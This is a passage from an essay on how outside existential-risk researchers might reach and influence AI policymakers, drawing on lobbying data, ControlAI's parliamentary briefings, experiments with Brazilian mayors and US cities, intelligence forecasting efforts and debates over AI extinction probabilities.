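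Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt favour AI applications because they could direct very large amounts of machine labour to useful problems, and because few people have explored them. 80,000 Hours finds this promising, but nobody knows which projects will help and some could do harm, so it wants only a few hundred thoughtful, entrepreneurial people to test the area before it recommends the work more widely.

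The essay argues for advocacy on the grounds that good safety measures already exist, but companies don't apply them and officials don't require them. It predicts that AI will take over much of the research, while people will still do the work of persuading others and building agreement. It also gives a pessimistic view of forecasting, one of the main forms of decision support, saying that policymakers have shown little interest in forecasts, even from people with good track records.

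The advocate who made the US count argues that research helps only in proportion to the number of people who take it to officials. A simple model of this multiplies the number of researchers by the number of advocates. With 258 people, an equal split would raise the product by 48% from its present level. Three advocates per researcher would raise it by only 11%, so going that far makes sense only if an extra advocate is worth more than the model assumes. That may be true, because a good paper stays available for years, while advocates must start again whenever a minister leaves. The model also assumes that researchers make good advocates. One commenter on the essay would move researchers into advocacy only if they are not among the top researchers and have some minimum skill at advocacy.

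Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer tools to political work partly because people can build tools in parallel, whereas in politics they must compete over a few important ways to influence policy. The head of CeSIA reports almost the opposite. He says one small team repeatedly found that it was the first to do such work. His experience is mostly in Europe and with international bodies, and he says he knows less about the United States. Political work could therefore be crowded in Washington but neglected at the UN, where he counts fewer than five core AI safety organisations. A newcomer could more easily be first at the UN, but would have less influence there over the American companies that build the most capable models.

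## Can outside researchers reach the people who decide?

Access means getting material to people who can act on it, when they can use it. Existential-risk researchers can often get access to ordinary legislators and their aides, even without initial contacts. There is much less evidence that they can reach ministers and senior officials, who make many of the decisions that a forecast or risk assessment could improve.

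### Scarce attention

A British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff. These figures come from *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez (2025), who works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Most of the staff who met ControlAI wanted to learn more about AI but often said they had no time.

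*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of lobbying for foreign interests in the United States, explains that legislators favour visitors who offer electoral support, including donations, or information relevant to policy. Most researchers can offer only information.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a field experiment that measured how much a record of donating helps people get meetings with congressional officials. In the summer of 2013, the campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the US House of Representatives, all from one party, each to meet about a dozen of its local supporters to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters had donated to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and randomly chose one in each group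 to receive an email calling the visitors donors. The other two received an email that called the visitors constituents but was otherwise the same. Neither email said that the visitors had given money to that particular member.

| Most senior person who agreed to attend | Visitors called donors | Visitors called constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior figure, including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff | 18.8% | 5.5% |
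| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they were over three times as likely to get one with someone senior. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because the top row represents only eight offices in one group and three in the other. Only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, too few to show whether the meetings changed anyone's position.

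Donors may not have the same advantage everywhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. Officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, but they can decline a meeting.

The constituents' results are the better guide for a researcher who doesn't donate. More than half of the offices agreed to meet after at most two emails, but only about one in 18 offered a meeting with anyone senior. A researcher with unusual expertise might do better than these constituents, and a researcher from outside the district might do worse.

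A meeting with a junior aide can still be valuable. ethanelasky (2026) says in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* that congressional staff sometimes write a bill or amendment themselves, and that members often rely on them for expertise.

### Competing lobbies

Companies compete for the same meetings. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Of the 97 meetings, 84 were with industry and trade associations (including ten with Google), 12 were with civil society and one was with academics or research institutes.

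Members of the European Parliament were a little more open. They registered 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with industry and about one in ten with civil society. Meetings peaked at 67 in March, when the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed strict rules for general-purpose AI. Outside researchers therefore face the most competition when their material would be most useful.

Companies can also provide more detailed help. Meta sent EU governments a 134-page document that set out the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council, with Meta's suggested wording in a fourth column. A small research group could perhaps do this for one article of a law, but probably not for dozens.

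The imbalance in Britain is similar. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry had 8.7 meetings for every one held by anyone else. Members of a group that works with ControlAI did the analysis, but its figures for ministers come from official disclosures.

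These counts measure contact, not influence. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies they may regulate, and companies disagree with each other. The counts also leave out advice officials get from their own analysts or published reports. Even so, only one of the 97 meetings was with academics, which is a poor sign for researchers who hope officials will seek them out.

### Secrecy and contracts

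Outside researchers often can't see what officials are deciding. The last stage of EU lawmaking is held in private, and Corporate Europe Observatory learned about some of the companies' proposals only through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. In the United States, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump in September to publish the confidential framework under which the government reviews advanced AI models. Researchers who don't know which tests the government uses will struggle to suggest better ones.

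Security clearance is a stricter barrier. In the United States, an agency or a contractor with classified work has to sponsor anyone who applies for one. Researchers who get a clearance cannot share classified information with colleagues who lack one. Researchers without a clearance can still give the government useful material. For example, an outside group could build an unclassified model of how an AI-assisted cyberattack might spread, and government analysts could run it with classified data.

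Procurement rules usually require public bodies to invite bids for larger contracts and check each bidder's finances and data security. These rules guard against waste and favouritism, but they give an advantage to consultancies with staff who write bids all year. A ten-person non-profit may not qualify until after the decision has been made.

Rules about who counts as independent can have a similar effect. Some proposed US laws would license outside organisations to evaluate AI systems. People involved in drafting them told ethanelasky that evaluators might have to be for-profit, wait before hiring former employees of leading AI companies, and refuse money from funders with ties to those companies. These conditions could exclude METR and Apollo, two of the best-known groups that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The conversations were private, so outsiders cannot check the wording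 of the conditions, and not every condition would affect every group.

### Staff turnover and changes of government

Contacts also change jobs. If a third do so each year, a group will have lost about 70% of its contacts after three years. Elections can remove contacts more abruptly. The Conservative Environment Network, which organises British Conservative MPs, had more than 130 of them at its peak but 49 after the 2024 election, according to lgonza.

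A researcher who studies food supplies after global catastrophes interviewed nine policy experts about how to deal with such problems. The experts said that many senior posts in US departments are political appointments, so advisers must form relationships quickly. In Britain, career civil servants do more of the work, which makes them worth knowing. The experts also warned that short grants prevent advocates from building credibility and waiting for an opportunity.

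A government can also lose interest in a whole subject. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but when the same series met in Paris in early 2025, it was called the "AI Action Summit". There the US vice president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone suggests in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that interest may have fallen because of changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition.

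The Trump administration scrapped a mandatory safety review for AI models on 20 January 2025, then partly reversed course on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary one. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Mythos, a model Anthropic launched in April 2026, had caused concern in Washington and Brussels. An adviser who specialised in the original review would have had little to offer the White House for more than 16 months.

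Legislators were paying more attention too. At a House subcommittee's discussion in April, members worried about humanity's survival, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Min's office. In September, US lawmakers called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher went public with concerns about AI escaping human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). By then there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

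On 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set the first deadlines. The companies involved are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). They are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

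The accord creates work for people who can test AI systems, but it gives companies more direct access to officials than it gives researchers. Auditors work for the companies, and four weeks is so short that companies will probably choose firms they already know.

Outside researchers may have a better chance with Congress. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the Congress that meets from January 2027 who have made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. Claude graded the statements first, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. Making a statement also takes little commitment. Earlier in 2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, but only about three who would push for safety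 even if it meant some personal sacrifice.

Researchers can prepare for these swings. Whittlestone recommends developing proposals that also serve other goals, such as plans for responding to a cyberattack on vital infrastructure, and having more ambitious proposals ready for when interest returns. Both kinds of work suit decision support, because a government that doesn't care about existential risk may still want a tested emergency plan.

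### Distrust of the messenger

Many congressional staff want to learn about AI but don't know whom to trust, according to ethanelasky. García Martínez found that an adviser from a campaign group could not make a convincing case for extinction risk on their own authority, so ControlAI showed lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, including Nobel laureates and the heads of leading AI companies. Some lawmakers suspected the company heads of exaggerating to attract investment, so García Martínez also pointed to scientists and former employees with less to gain.

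Fear of seeming odd can change what researchers say. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risks. They worried that officials would dismiss the submission if they disagreed with a risk it named. CeSIA refused to sign it and sent its own. But CeSIA had itself removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now regrets. Such caution may help researchers get a meeting with an official, but they may then leave out their main point.

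### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has published the most detailed record of researchers and advocates trying to overcome these barriers. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 British lawmakers. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

García Martínez first looked for lawmakers interested in AI, which was slow. Writing to lawmakers without an introduction worked better than expected, as long as ControlAI kept following up. A typical briefing lasted 45 minutes and avoided technical terms. García Martínez tried to end each one by asking for an introduction to a colleague.

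About 80% to 85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, and many were glad to be able to ask basic questions. Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and they found it refreshing to hear about the risks. Because politicians are usually polite to visitors, García Martínez looked for actions rather than compliments. One in three lawmakers agreed to support a public statement that AI poses an extinction risk and that the most advanced systems need regulation.

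By May 2026 the British campaign had 125 supporters, according to lgonza. ControlAI had about three full-time advisers, none of whom had started with parliamentary contacts, and had held more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians it met who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Their support led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency.

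These are good results for a small team, but they come from ControlAI and people close to it. García Martínez does not say how many lawmakers ignored the emails. Those who accepted a briefing were probably more open to the subject than the rest, so a larger campaign might persuade a smaller share.

ControlAI's Canadian campaign suggests that the method works elsewhere. Samuel Buteau, a former senior safety scientist in AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's group, began meeting Canadian lawmakers in July 2025. Writing as Ishual (2026), he reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that he has briefed more than 135 of them in person, including over 100 of about 335 MPs. More than 40 Canadian lawmakers now publicly support a statement calling for an international ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's staff have also testified to parliamentary committees, including at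 Senate of Canada hearings in April 2026.

Most of the people briefed in Washington were aides. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that people not identified as donors can get meetings, but rarely with anyone senior.

All three campaigns were advocacy, which needs a different kind of access from decision support. A campaign that collects signatures can approach several hundred lawmakers and move on when one declines, whereas a team with a forecast about a particular licensing rule may have only five people worth reaching. The team needs to reach them in the weeks before they decide, probably more than once, and they have to trust it enough to say which options they are considering. ControlAI has shown that lawmakers will listen to strangers talk about extinction,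 but its British briefings went mostly to people outside government.

The experts on food supplies were also fairly hopeful about advocacy on disasters such as a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, which could cool the planet and ruin harvests. In a survey for the same project, six of seven respondents gave at least a 10% chance that ten full-time advocates could achieve a policy breakthrough in their country, and three gave more than 50%. A pessimist put the chance at about 5%, because politicians and their advisers knew so little about the danger.

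This evidence is weak because the sample was tiny and the experts all had some interest in effective altruism. They did, however, distinguish between getting a government to keep a plan on file, which can be fairly easy, and getting officials to use it, which may never happen. The project team knew of no government grant for preparing food supplies for such an event.

### Routes into government

Researchers who find the outside too distant can look for a role closer to the decision. Each route trades some freedom for better access.

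| Route | What it gives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Government post | Early sight of decisions, and sometimes secret material | Freedom to publish and to criticise the government |
| Fellowship | A temporary place inside, with training and introductions | A fixed term, which may end just as the fellow becomes useful |
| Job with a legislator | A hand in writing bills and amendments | The legislator's priorities come first, and an election can end the job |
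| Commissioned study | A client with a question and a deadline | The client chooses the question, and bidding takes time |
| Official scientific panel | Authority that politicians can cite | Slow work, and wording that many members must accept |

For people in AI safety who want to start small, ethanelasky recommends contacting a local legislator's office, asking for the aide who handles technology, and bringing a memo of half a page to three pages. This takes several hours. Some congressional and state offices will hire people with a technical background directly, and others can enter through the Horizon fellowship.

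To work closely with policymakers, researchers may have to study something other than the risk that worries them most. CeSIA is helping the EU's AI Office develop tests for harmful manipulation by AI systems. This brings it into regular contact with a regulator, but its head is most worried about loss of control.

Official panels involve a similar trade-off. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, discussed the danger of losing control of AI. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited it at the Munich Security Conference and called such a loss potentially catastrophic. Few independent researchers could get a minister to repeat their warning at such an event. But when the panel published an update in October 2025, Connor Leahy, now ControlAI's US director, complained that it left out superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control altogether.

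### Are existential-risk researchers a good fit?

Outside researchers' main advantage is their rare technical knowledge, which helps them see, for example, which parts of a company's safety report deserve suspicion. A career official may know far better how to write a regulation but be unable to judge whether a proposed test would catch a deceptive model.

Independence from industry is a weaker advantage than it seems. According to ethanelasky, congressional staff especially want to meet current and former employees of AI companies. Those people's ties to industry could disqualify them under some of the draft licensing rules. Many safety groups also take money from a funder whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Researchers who disclose such ties at the start give officials less reason to distrust them later.

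Having few contacts matters less in parliaments than inside governments. ControlAI built its British network from nothing in 16 months, but only about one of its recorded contacts was a meeting with a minister. Lack of government experience may be harder to fix, because an outsider may not know who is drafting a rule, when its text will be final, or which options the law allows. Buteau's success shows that a safety scientist can learn to brief politicians, but he is only one person and he chose the work, and ethanelasky expects little benefit from people who struggle to talk to anyone outside the technology industry.

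The earlier example of a minister and a biological weapon shows how much the route can matter. It assumed a 20% chance that sound, new analysis would arrive in time, and a 0.5% chance of success overall. Suppose instead that the analysis has a 5% chance of arriving in time if an outsider sends the minister's office an unsolicited email, and a 60% chance if it comes from a colleague inside the department. The overall chance of success is then 0.125% for the outsider and 1.5% for the insider, which is 12 times as high. Even if a government job left a researcher with only a quarter of the time for analysis, their work would still achieve three times as much as the outsider's.

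That comparison assumes that the insider remains free to raise the subject and that the minister is equally likely to act on either person's advice. It also leaves out an easier option, in which the outsider gives the analysis to the insider. For most researchers this is probably better than trying to befriend ministers, since one well-placed official can use the work of many outsiders.

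## Do policymakers act on better information?

Local politicians sometimes change a policy after seeing research, at least when the change is cheap and nobody opposes it. It is much less certain whether national leaders would do the same with a costly, disputed measure. Nobody has run an experiment to test whether decision support changes policymakers' decisions on existential risk, so the evidence there comes from case histories, interviews and games.

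### Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with leaders from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors are good subjects because they are directly elected and have considerable personal power over local policy.

In the first experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipalities. The researchers then described a real study of such a programme, giving only its location and sample size, and asked how many tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States the officials would give up to learn the result. On average, they offered tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the result moved their estimates towards it, and they moved further if the study was large. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

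DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, describe a related experiment by Vivalt and Coville in which 400 participants divided outside funding between programmes such as cash transfers and school meals. The participants were recruited at workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. According to Hjort and colleagues, Vivalt and Coville also found that evidence changed people's beliefs substantially. But officials can revise an estimate without having to defend a new policy.

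The second experiment therefore measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained what earlier trials had found and gave the mayors a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether they were sending such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, to about 42%.

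Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised adoption by about four percentage points. One more municipality sent letters for roughly every 26 mayors invited.

The evidence may not explain the whole effect. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, and Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The mayors also had little reason to refuse, since the letters were cheap and the session came from a trusted association of municipalities. A researcher who wants a minister to restrict advanced AI has neither advantage.

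### American cities

DellaVigna and colleagues followed 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. Conditions for adoption were close to ideal because the cities had chosen to take part, their own staff helped design the messages, and the results came from their own residents. Even so, when the researchers contacted the departments two to six years later, the cities had adopted only 27% of the changes.

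| Circumstances of the trial | Share of changes adopted |
|---|---|
| The change made results worse | 25% |
| The change improved results, but perhaps by chance | 25% |
| The change clearly improved results | 30% |
| The city's contact person had left | 19% |
| The city's contact person still worked there | 33% |
| The trial created a new message | 12% |
| The trial altered a message the city already sent | 67% |

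Stronger evidence made surprisingly little difference. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of changes with the weakest results to 38% for the third with the strongest, though there were too few trials to rule out a moderate effect. The gap in adoption between new and existing messages was much larger, at 55 percentage points. Academics and behavioural specialists had predicted a gap of 11 points.

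DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is organisational inertia. If a city already sends a letter, staff only have to change the wording. If the trial created the letter, someone has to arrange to send it again, and in most cases nobody did. The researchers found the same gap between departments of a single city, so the explanation is probably not that better-run departments are more likely to have letters already. The gap was also similar for online messages, so the cost of printing doesn't explain it.

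The researchers also asked city employees what would help them adopt more of the successful changes. Employees thought it was important for their leaders to make adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options. On average, the trials improved the outcomes that cities cared about by 0.89 percentage points. Adopting everything that worked would have improved them by 2.70 points, so the cities missed about two thirds of the possible benefit even though the research had succeeded.

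This suggests that before starting a study, researchers should find out which existing document or procedure their results could change. A forecast about AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, is more likely to be useful if a ministry is already revising its emergency plan and has someone responsible for the chapter on cyberattacks.

### Crowd forecasting in US intelligence

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how US intelligence agencies paid for two new forecasting methods and then hardly used them, even though forecasting is part of their job.

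One was a prediction market, which opened on the agencies' classified network in 2010. Analysts used points to trade contracts on world events. For example, a contract might pay one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 0.6 points would then imply about a 60% chance of a test. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

The other method came from the tournament that Tetlock's team won. Participants stated probabilities directly instead of trading. The team trained its forecasters, put them in groups and gave more weight to those with the best records. Its forecasts were more accurate than the prediction market's.

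Samotin and colleagues add that the market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. On 99 questions, the market's forecasts were closer to what happened than the reports' by 11 percentage points on average. The reports mostly used phrases such as "cannot rule out", so five analysts had to guess what probabilities the writers meant. The analysts' own forecasts, made before they read the reports, were about as accurate as the market's. The reports may have scored badly partly because vague prose is hard to turn into numbers. That would still be a problem for policymakers, who have to interpret the same prose.

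One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across agencies, took it over for a time, then returned it to IARPA, the research agency that had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their remit, and funding ended in 2020. None of the officials knew of any attempt to use forecasts from the tournament's method in a finished report.

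To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 current and former national security professionals. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews. No office was responsible for including the forecasts in reports, some managers may have feared a permanent record of their mistakes, and a market gives junior analysts as much say as senior ones. In 56% of the interviews, people said decision-makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities, and in 48% they said people didn't know how well the methods worked. One former analyst had assumed the forecasters were bored colleagues without real jobs. Only 8% said the tools were hard to use, and 8% said people distrusted methods they couldn't see.

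Many interviewees thought a senior official could solve much of the problem by asking for the forecasts. One suggested putting some in the president's daily intelligence briefing, because other offices would then want the same attention for their work. Sixty percent favoured requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it, but others expected analysts to treat such a rule as a formality.

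These opinions come from people with some connection to forecasting, and other analysts might give different reasons. But this group agrees with the American city employees that leaders' priorities matter a great deal. Samotin and colleagues expect AI tools to face many of the same obstacles.

One interviewee raised the more basic objection that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the probability of an event is 20% or 40%. This is true of some decisions but not others. In the earlier model of a race between two countries, raising a government's estimate of the risk from 10% to 30% could change its choice, but raising it from 30% to 50% would not. Forecasters therefore need to know roughly what estimate would change a policymaker's decision, which is hard to learn without talking to the policymaker.

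Later attempts have not lasted either. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran a public forecasting platform called Foretell, which moved to the University of Maryland and became INFER. INFER described its users as including US policymakers in the intelligence agencies and the departments of defence and state. The research organisation RAND then took it over, aiming to make it the world's leading crowd-forecasting programme on US policy questions (RAND 2024), and still described it in those terms in May 2025 (RAND 2025). The programme has since closed, and RAND keeps only an archive. It may have closed for reasons unrelated to uptake.

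RAND researchers are still working on forecasting. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) want to fit it to the structured techniques that intelligence analysts already use. The results from American cities suggest that this is more promising than asking analysts to consult a separate website.

### Proposals that came too early

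More than a decade ago, the Global Priorities Project tried to interest the British government in policies on extinction risk, poverty and other problems. Niel Bowerman described the results for the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he was a director. The team drew up hundreds of ideas and had more than a dozen meetings with politicians, advisers and civil servants. Meetings were easier to get than expected, but officials set aside the overwhelming majority of the proposals without looking into them further.

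Most of the rejected ideas would have cost money or lost political support. For example, officials thought building more disaster shelters was too weird and raising immigration was too unpopular. The team kept two proposals for informing policymakers about new technologies long enough to investigate them properly.

The first was an international panel on the risks of biotechnology, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Steve Stedman, a former UN assistant secretary-general, had already discussed such a panel with more than 50 experts. He found no senior expert willing to lead it and little confidence that it would succeed, so he returned the rest of his funding. Biologists still disagreed about which experiments were too dangerous, so a panel would have had no consensus to report. They also had less to gain from issuing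 warnings, which could lead to restrictions on their own work, than climate scientists, whose warnings had brought more research money.

The second proposal was a parliamentary committee inquiry into unprecedented technological risks. The government has to reply in writing to such a committee's report. But committees rely on what witnesses tell them, and hardly anyone had yet studied what a government could do about these risks. A sympathetic committee member would also have had to spend a lot of time on the inquiry.

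Bowerman was surprised by how readily officials accepted there was a problem. The conversation then turned to solutions, where his team had least to say. The officials expected his team to develop solutions, so they did not start to work on any themselves. They lacked workable options, which another estimate of the danger would not have provided. This is encouraging for decision support, which can include designing and comparing policies, but discouraging for researchers who hope a good forecast will be enough.

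Politicians and civil servants in several departments read the team's report on technological risks, and the government's chief scientist invited the team to write a chapter on existential risk for an annual report. Bowerman does not describe any decision that changed as a result. The proposals might do better now, since researchers have had years to work out policies and Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* has shown that an expert panel on AI is possible.

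Governments can also require such analysis by law. One intelligence official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues thought agencies produced only what the law made them produce. A 2022 US law called for an assessment of global catastrophic risks, which RAND produced. But a report can satisfy such a law without changing any plan or budget. Requiring a written reply to the recommendations, as the British government must give parliamentary committees, at least makes someone consider them.

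### Lessons from a game about AI

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. Each turn, they choose their policies and research without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator decides what happens. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities, among other places, but the list of clients does not identify any as a government.

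Teams often reached "radically transformative AI", the game's most advanced level of technology. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the chance to wait. No team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about the risks and had spent much of the game talking about safety. Games often went better when players paused development before the most powerful systems existed.

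The facilitators concluded that providing information and lobbying are not enough to change how people develop and govern AI, and that incentives must also change. They also had the impression that playing the game could greatly change people's beliefs about AI, which would mean that the players went ahead despite learning a lot about the danger.

This is weak evidence about real ministers. Players may have raced because they thought a company would, and losing a game harms nobody. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and interpreted the results. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. But the pattern fits the race model, in which a government that understands the risk still races if its rival does. Analysis that reaches leaders early enough for them to make an agreement is therefore more likely to help than a warning just before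 deployment.

### Should officials trust extinction probabilities?

Officials may sometimes be right to ignore a forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to forecasting in general.

Forecasters have to rely on their own judgement to estimate the risk of extinction by AI, and their judgements differ enormously. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining the frequency of small impacts with the physics of big ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop.

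Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Superforecasters and AI experts spent months trying to persuade each other, and few of them changed their minds. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of estimates were at or below | Close to 0% | 0.25% |
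| Median | 0.38% | 3% |
| A quarter of estimates were at or above | 1% | 12% |

Track records are very weak evidence of how well people forecast rare events, so trusting the people with the best records would not settle the matter. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and a second gives the same answers except that she never goes below 1%. The second would give a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance, which is 10,000 times too high.

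The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, only one event in 100 has a probability below the second forecaster's minimum. Her mistakes worsen her average score by about 0.0000003, while luck moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3, a million times as much. Because the effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that she is worse.

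Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both tendencies could bias estimates of the risk from AI. Officials can also misread these estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

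Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government that stops people from releasing AI models openly owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess is not enough. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on such questions.

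The best reply came from a reader of the essay, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, or that they would make extinction more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is low, but wanted them to do some good if it is high too. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, which may be a good principle for a democracy but isn't evidence that the risk is low.

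A government that leaves AI unrestricted is also making a choice, which is wise only if the risk is below some level. Analysts can work out that level without knowing the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy costs $10 billion and would reduce the chance of extinction by a hundredth of whatever it is now. The country has 330 million people, and its government is willing to spend $5 million to save a life. The policy is then worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above

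$10 billion / (1% × 330 million × $5 million) = 0.06%

Both medians in the tournament are well above this threshold, so the superforecasters and the AI experts could disagree about the risk and still agree on the policy. If the policy cost $1 trillion instead, the chance would have to be above 6%. Neither median is that high, but more than a quarter of the AI experts might still support the policy. The disagreement over probabilities therefore matters much more for the expensive policy.

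The assumed effect of the policy is the weakest number in this calculation. Another reader observed that a government cannot learn from a probability of doom what any particular policy would change. For asteroids, researchers can estimate the risk if nobody acts, then estimate how much a defence would reduce it. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a bare probability of extinction is a poor basis for an expensive policy. Researchers could help more by estimating what each option would do, but they have no long record of success at that either.

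### From reminder letters to AI policy

Uptake is probably lower for costly, disputed policies than the rates found in Brazil and the United States. A mayor can order reminder letters without opposition, whereas a minister who wants to require licences for AI models has to overcome opposition from companies that would lose money and colleagues who fear falling behind other countries. The earlier example of a minister and a biological weapon assumed a 10% chance that good analysis, delivered in time, would change the decision. That is about as large as the effect on mayors who attended the session, even though the minister's decision is much harder.

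Reminder letters also bring visible results within months. A policy that prevents a catastrophe may never produce anything a politician can point to, and its supporters may have to defend the expense for decades.

Governments do expand policies after testing them. Wang and Yang studied 633 policy trials in China, on subjects such as carbon trading and farm insurance, and found that 54% led to a national policy, according to DellaVigna and colleagues. But ministries were already considering these policies, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens when an outsider proposes something officials haven't asked for.

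The finding about inertia is more likely to carry over. If cities often fail to resend a letter that worked in a trial, a government will probably find it even harder to set up and staff a new AI regulator. Researchers may have more success proposing additions to work that already has a budget, such as a new test for the UK AI Security Institute to run or a new scenario for a planned emergency exercise.

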